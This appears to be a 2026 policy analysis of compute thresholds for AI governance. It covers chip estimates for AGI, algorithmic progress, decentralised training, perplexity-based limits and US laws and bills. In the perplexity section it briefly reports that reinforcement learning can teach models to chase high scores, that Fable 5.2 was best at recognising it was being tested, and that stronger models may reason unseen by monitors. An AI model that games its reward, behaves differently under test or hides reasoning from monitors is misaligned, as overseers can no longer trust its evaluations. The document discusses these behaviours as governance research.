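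The table converts these estimates into numbers of chips. The FLOP figures in the rows marked "trend" come from applying fivefold yearly growth to the forecasters' dates; the forecasters did not publish them.

| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | H100s for 100 days | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 290 | 80 |
| Trend, superhuman AI researcher during 2027 | 1.5 to 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 440,000 to 2.2 million | 120,000 to 600,000 |
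| AI 2027 scenario, superhuman coder | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5.8 million | 1.6 million |
| AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence | 4 × 10²⁸ | 12 million | 3.2 million |
| Trend, automated coder in January 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 58 million | 16 million |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The biological estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, too much to be useful for choosing a threshold. The others differ by a factor of about 130, and recent evidence favours the lower figures in that range. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Yet the largest known training run is much smaller than the scenario projected. If AI is ahead of schedule with less computation than Dean expected, AGI may also need less. In that case, the final training run for the first AGI would take between a few hundred thousand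 and a few million H100s for 100 days, and the developer's whole fleet would be several times larger. The requirement would then fall as methods improved.

### Leading, following and running

All of these estimates are for the first developer to build AGI. Later developers can learn from the first, and someone who obtains a finished model does not have to train one.

**Leading** means outpacing the competition, so the number of chips it takes depends on how many rivals have. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch AI saw signs of similar growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A developer with a tenth as many could still build AGI first by having better ideas, but testing ideas also takes chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that many of the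 most important advances, including the modern language model and the reasoning model, came from Google and OpenAI, which have a great deal of compute. If an agreement stopped the largest developers, leading would take far fewer chips, and someone who carried on with 100,000 might be in front.

**Following** takes less compute because other developers have already found out what works. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors learn where to look once they hear that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a few months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

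Followers can also train on the outputs of a leading model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The savings are larger for narrow skills such as mathematics, but they are limited because smaller copies perform worse. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the copy scored 73% on a hard mathematics test, against 80% for the original. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%.

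Suppose a follower can match Astra with a fifth of the computation. Its final training run would take about 54,000 H100s for 100 days, or 15,000 for a year. Followers also need to run experiments. If the ratio of experiments to final training were the same as Denain and Wu found for MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole R&D effort would occupy between 66,000 and 120,000 H100s for a year. By the same kind of calculation, the leader's R&D took about 750,000 H100s for a year. A follower who stole the leader's training recipe could skip most of the experiments. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

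Followers also depend on the leading developers. If those developers stopped, or kept their best models to themselves, followers would have no new outputs to train on and would have to do more of the research on their own.

**Running** a stolen or openly released model takes far fewer chips, and the main constraint is memory. Dean expected the largest models of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 holds about 90 gigabytes by Dean's figures, so 56 could store the model, and a few more would provide the working memory to run it. Dean also expected developers to compress the best model to about 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, even as it became superintelligent. A model that size would fit on 16 H100s.

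Smaller models need even less hardware. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that any ability of the leading models is likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. This may not hold for AGI, because small models often do better on standard tests than in general use, and developers may not release the weights of a system that powerful.

One copy of an AGI is also much less useful than a large workforce of them. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026, Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if they all ran on cheap models. More capable agents require more hardware. In Dean's scenario, the leading company runs 600,000 copies of its best model at the end of 2027 on chips with as much memory bandwidth as 2 million H100s. Each copy thinks dozens of times faster than a person. At that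 ratio of copies to chips, a thief with 10,000 H100s could run about 3,000 copies.

Three thousand AI copies working as fast researchers could do a great deal of harm or good, but they would have trouble building a better AI than themselves. They would need chips for experiments and for training the successor, which would leave fewer chips to run the copies. If the thief gave half the chips, 5,000 H100s, to a single training run the size of Astra's, the run would take about 15 years, unless the copies found a much more efficient way to train.

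## Why a fixed chip threshold loses accuracy

A limit of 100,000 chips is based on an estimate of what that many chips can do, which keeps changing. Developers find training methods that need fewer operations, and chip makers sell faster chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, which makes a large holding easier to divide. They can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model compute for longer when it answers, or by training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

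### Better algorithms

Algorithmic improvements let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each word passes through only some of the model's parameters, so each training step takes less computation. Researchers estimate the overall rate of progress by comparing how much compute it took to train models from different years to the same test scores.

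Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training vary a lot. Older research cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. One commenter objected that this result came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any well-designed successor would look efficient by comparison.

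Suppose the FLOP needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is towards the low end of these estimates. Take a capability that today needs 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, again at 40% of peak speed.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days | Today's equivalent of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100,000 |
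| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 2.7 million |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 3,700 in three years. If the limit is still 100,000 chips then, someone just under it could do a training run that would take 2.7 million chips with today's methods. The run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,300 after three years if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, and about 460 if they improved sixfold.

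Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says most of the company's 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train because of better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on its internal research. The developer would still need a great many chips for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

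A training threshold may go out of date sooner than a possession threshold. A limit of 100,000 chips in use would have covered Anthropic, which was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, but a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of its models. The possession threshold has less of an advantage for developers following the leaders, because they need fewer experiments.

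In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov doubted that the news was fatal to agreements based on compute. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 would then take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are right, the number of H100s needed to train a model like Fable 5.0 in 100 days fell from about 87,000 to 29,000 in less than a year.

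### Faster chips

A limit on the number of chips, unlike one set in H100-equivalents, doesn't adjust for faster chips. The 3,700 H100s in the example have about as much computing power as 1,500 of Nvidia's B300s, which came out about three years after the H100.

The choice of precision may also matter more for newer chips. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, compared with about twice for the H100. A Rubin chip would therefore count as less than half as many H100s if an agreement measured 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed.

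Chip makers are also selling more chips, and the world's stock roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026. If it doubled every year for three more years, 100,000 H100-equivalents would shrink from 0.25% of the stock to 0.03%, and many more companies would own that many. An unchanged limit would then cover more than a handful of large owners and still miss some of those who could build the dangerous system.

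### Training at distant sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so developers keep them close together and connect them with very fast links. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In a test on small language models with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo reduced communication 500-fold and performed as well as ordinary training.

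The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over three continents. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion words and word fragments, so its run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, around one sixteen-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's. The run showed that the method works over the internet, but not how much efficiency a developer would lose at the scale of the largest models.

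A limit of 100,000 chips per site would not cover a developer with twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. The same limit per holder would, if inspectors could tell that the sites had the same owner. But if twenty separate owners of 10,000 chips each pooled them for one run, none would exceed either limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement may have to ban research on decentralised training because such research would undermine verification.

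### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and longer reasoning usually gives better answers. A developer can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that techniques like these can cut training compute by a factor of about ten, but increase the compute used for each answer by at least the same factor.

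A training threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses to produce answers. A possession threshold includes the chips that supply it, but a holder below the limit can still make up for less training by using more compute per answer, though it can then run fewer copies of the model. In the AI 2027 scenario, 10,000 H100s could run about 3,000 copies. If each answer took ten times as much compute, they could run only 300. That might be enough to design one weapon, but it would do much less to automate a research programme.

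### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation saves followers compute, but it also complicates accounting, because a follower's total leaves out the operations used to train the stronger model. Pistillo and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data. That adds the compute used to produce the stronger model's outputs, but not the much larger amount used to train it.

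Distillation may also explain some of Anthropic's low training totals. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5, a larger Anthropic model. If so, a developer without access to Mythos 5 would need more compute to repeat the work than Anthropic's totals suggest. Under an agreement that stopped further training, existing models could still be used for distillation later unless the agreement also restricted access to them.

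### More developers and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper training. The **access effect** is that more actors can reach a given level of performance. The **performance effect** is that each actor can reach a higher level with the resources it already has. In the example above, a holder of 3,700 H100s can after three years do a training run that used to take 100,000. A holder of 100,000 still has 27 times as much computing power and can do a run that used to take 2.7 million.

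For this reason, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to keep discovering new capabilities first. This gives governments some time to study a dangerous capability and prepare defences before it spreads. How much the lead helps depends on the danger. A company with a better model can find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker with a weaker model exploits them. But if a system is dangerous because nobody can control it, a rival's better system may not protect against it.

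An agreement that halted only the largest owners would stop them from moving further ahead, but access would keep widening for everyone else. The agreement would probably slow that widening, because small holders would have to find out which algorithmic ideas work at scale with few chips to test them on. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues finding that several of the most important algorithmic advances bring different gains at small and large scale. Industry researchers also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones.

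### Hooker's objection and the defence of a first filter

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which beat Falcon 180B (2023) using about a fifth of the training compute. Developers can also improve a model after training while adding little to its FLOP total, and nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the models released each year and an index that combines several measures of risk.

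Heim and Koessler agree in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. But regulators need a measure that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can check, and Heim and Koessler think compute meets those needs better than the alternatives. They would use it as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. The results would then help determine which precautions a developer must take.

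Much of the disagreement is about how often the filter would miss a dangerous model. A developer whose harmless model is selected loses some time on reports and tests, but nobody tests a dangerous model that the filter misses. Anthropic's low training totals support Hooker on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument still works for a lower threshold, because they always expected regulators to update the number.

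Their defence is weaker for a participation threshold, because an actor below it is outside the agreement and inspectors have no right under the agreement to look at it. With a first filter, a regulator can follow up with tests and can investigate a developer below the line if other evidence looks worrying.

### Revising or lowering the limit

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly, perhaps through a treaty body with power to change it. If the number of chips needed for AGI falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold that officials revise annually will be up to three times too high just before each revision, and one they revise every three years will be up to 27 times too high. Officials would also have to agree on how fast algorithms are improving, and every reduction would put more chip owners over the threshold, some of them in countries that never signed the treaty.

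The threshold cannot be lowered indefinitely. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold equivalent to 100,000 H100s would have to drop to 16 in about eight years, or in less than five if the factor is six. Sixteen H100s is the limit for unmonitored facilities in MIRI's draft treaty.

A lower starting threshold takes longer to become outdated. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for regulators to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 机器之心. Lowering it from 10²⁶ would offset about two years of progress at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold. It would also cover more developers, since 2,900 H100s can do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Pistillo and colleagues see sparing universities and small companies as an advantage of high thresholds.

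Another option is to limit all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable, instead of the size of any one run. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade, but it would restrict safety research and service to customers. They would exempt some of that work and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capabilities work as exempt, and someone would have to settle the disputes.

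### Restricting research on algorithms

Research restrictions would slow the discovery of better algorithms, whereas the remedies above respond after researchers have found them. Scher, who works at MIRI, argues that a lasting halt needs both chip controls and limits on research, because progress in algorithms and data would otherwise continue.

Much algorithmic research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. About half also took less than around 10²¹ FLOP of total computation, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

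Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have relevant skills. The paper lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors at AI companies, AI systems that check a company's code for banned research, and international search warrants. Some have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice, though none has done so. Other measures are doubtful, such as polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

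Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the worldwide effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the saving that now takes one year would take ten. The 100,000 H100s in the example would then fall to about 72,000 after three years, instead of 3,700. This calculation may be too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

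Governments would have to monitor researchers' computers and review papers before publication, and some would have to imprison people for work that is now legal and often useful. AI systems that do research would make enforcement even harder, since a small model is easy to copy and hard to find. However, Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

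### Limiting capability instead of compute

Officials could also set a limit on what a model can do, however many chips it took. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

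log-perplexity = −(sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of pieces

Lower scores are better. If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, and its log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, would be about 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Researchers measure loss after this stage and before reinforcement learning.

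Under the proposal summarised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed agreed limits of this kind on November 30, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

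This would solve part of the problem with chip thresholds. A developer who finds a better pretraining algorithm reaches the limit with fewer chips, but still has to stop there. OpenAI's figures also gave warning of an acceleration that chip counts would not have shown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured it on a small set of text from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement.

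In reply, Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit, which 机器之心 relays in detail. One is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
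|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also points out that a company could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make the finished model score worse on capability tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

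Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest model to the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model, Fable 5.2, was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can reason more without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that risk but thinks better monitoring models can offset some of it.

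A perplexity limit would lose accuracy over time, as a chip limit does. Ivanov compared 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

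Scores are also hard to compare across companies because they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the companies use different scales, so the numbers do not show which model predicts text better. A shared limit would need a common test set that developers could not train on.

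Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would test unreleased models. All of this requires access to the model, but a secret project with 3,700 chips would not submit its model for testing and might be too small for inspectors to find.

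## US rules on computing power at home

The US government has only once required owners of large AI clusters to report them, under an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months. The American laws that now use a compute threshold apply to companies that train large models, so a company that only owned chips and rented them out would have no duties under these laws, however many chips it had.

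### Executive order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they didn't train models.

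The order set a temporary threshold for each duty, to apply until Commerce chose its own. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations of training, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, counting only machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition excluded large collections of poorly connected chips.

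A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster of 8,000 H100s could do the same in a year, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The possession threshold therefore covered only those who could do a very large training run quickly.

The order also asked for a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Until Commerce set other criteria, a training run counted only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer who spread the run over a year on 8,000 or 9,000 rented H100s would have met the first condition but not the second, so the cloud company would not have had to report the run.

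### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The order did not specify the precision of the operations, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. It also did not mention sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and, in ideal cases, doubles its speed. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure. Depending on the precision and whether sparsity is counted, the number of H100s needed to reach the order's threshold varies by a factor of four.

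| Chip and method of counting | Peak operations per second, per chip | Chips in a 10²⁰ cluster |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 trillion | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,980 trillion | 51,000 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3,960 trillion | 25,000 |
| B300, 8-bit | 5,000 trillion | 20,000 |
| B300, 4-bit | 15,000 trillion | 6,700 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s in one building would have had to report them if their capacity was counted in 8-bit operations, but not if it was counted in 16-bit operations. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" supports the 8-bit count, since developers can train models in 8-bit arithmetic.

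The threshold also applied to each cluster separately. Someone with ten data centres of 20,000 H100s each would have had 200,000 chips without having a reportable cluster, even if the calculation of computing power included sparsity.

### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

BIS first collected this information through a mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would email BIS every quarter if they had started, or planned to start within six months, training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with no further activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

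The proposal changed the definition of a cluster by excluding sparsity, raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. A company could no longer have avoided reporting by dividing a cluster between two neighbouring buildings with a fast link between them. Sites that trained together over slow connections would still have counted separately. BIS again did not specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could still mean 50,000 H100s or 100,000.

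The reporting duty covered American citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. An American cloud company would therefore have had to report a large cluster that its Irish branch ran. If an Irish subsidiary owned the cluster instead, the rule apparently would not have applied.

The draft regulation required BIS's questions to cover training activities, model weights, safety tests and other risks, all of which concerned models. BIS could have asked about other topics, and the order still required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. But the draft gave much less detail about chips than about models.

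BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. A threshold of 10²⁰ would cover far more sites today. The 60 or so very large data centres that Epoch AI counted in July 2026 averaged about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, four times the 8-bit threshold, although some are outside the United States.

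### State laws that regulate developers

After the revocation, states adopted the training threshold but not the cluster threshold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The California and New York laws both define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later changes to the model, such as reinforcement learning. Revenue matters only for a second category, large frontier developers, which in California are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new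 frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs that a consensus is forming around such plans.

If a start-up rents 35,000 H100s from Oracle for three months and trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, the start-up becomes a frontier developer. Oracle, one of the world's five largest owners of AI chips, has no duties unless it trains such a model itself.

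Better algorithms also weaken these laws. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. A company that has trained even one larger model remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic cannot escape the laws by training only smaller models from now on. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, and a smaller model seems to be exempt however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

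### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Based on their published descriptions, none would create a chip register.

The **FRONTIER Act**, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed thresholds. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, all for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would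 have to register with the Commerce Department, which would publish the list. The public would learn which companies build frontier models, but not where their chips are or who owns them.

Under the July text, the new regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help if ordinary companies started doing runs of 10²⁶ operations and the law covered too many of them. But dangerous models will probably need fewer operations each year, and only Congress could extend the law to those that fell below the threshold. Order 14110 had let Commerce change its thresholds in either direction.

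The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden all three state laws as well, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place.

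The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, would require a licence to release an advanced model. By the time a developer applied for the licence, it would already have the chips and the finished model. A developer that planned to use its model secretly or only internally might never apply.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on computing power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs include computing power, so the office could presumably limit how many chips a developer used for research, or how quickly that number grew.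 Officials would set the limits and could revise them without a new law. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes".

Most of the bill's measures would begin after 18 months. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would increase eightfold before the first limit applied. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

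Other federal proposals use simpler triggers. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

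A bill on emergency shutdowns sets its computing threshold in dollars. The Office of Rep. Lieu, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, says the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, larger training runs would fall below a fixed dollar threshold.

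### The dispute over a lower threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

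Sacks has a point if the law uses a compute threshold alone. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But lawmakers can exclude start-ups by adding a spending test. A low compute threshold would then cover efficient models, while the spending test would limit the duties to rich companies. However, a small company with a very efficient and dangerous model would be exempt.

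Some supporters of regulation disliked Anthropic's draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### A California bill on how companies use their chips

State Senator Josh Becker introduced California's SB 27, which combines the two tests, on December 7, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that its main limits would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of their compute that these developers could use for such research, which includes training, experiments and running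 AI agents. They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate their own research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

Large developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their compute among research, risk reduction and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. No American law has required such reports before. Unlike the information on cluster power that officials would have received under Order 14110, these reports would show how companies used their chips.

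The cap is a share of a developer's compute, so it rises as the developer gets more chips. Under a 40% cap, a developer with 2 million H100-equivalents could use 800,000 for research. If it added another million to serve new customers, it could use 1.2 million for research. The cap would still immediately affect a company like OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research and development in 2025.

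The table compares the triggers of the rules and bills that specify one.

| Rule or bill | Compute trigger | Additional test | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP for models; 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters | None | Developers and cluster owners |
| SB 53 and RAISE | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue, for the heavier duties | Developers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Developers |
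| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue and spending, for the heavier duties | Developers |
| Emergency shutdown bill | $100 million of computing power | $500 million in revenue from the systems | Developers |
| SB 27, limits on research | 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 billion a year on research | Developers |

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on September 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A voluntary accord covers the companies that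 sign it, so it can work without a compute threshold.

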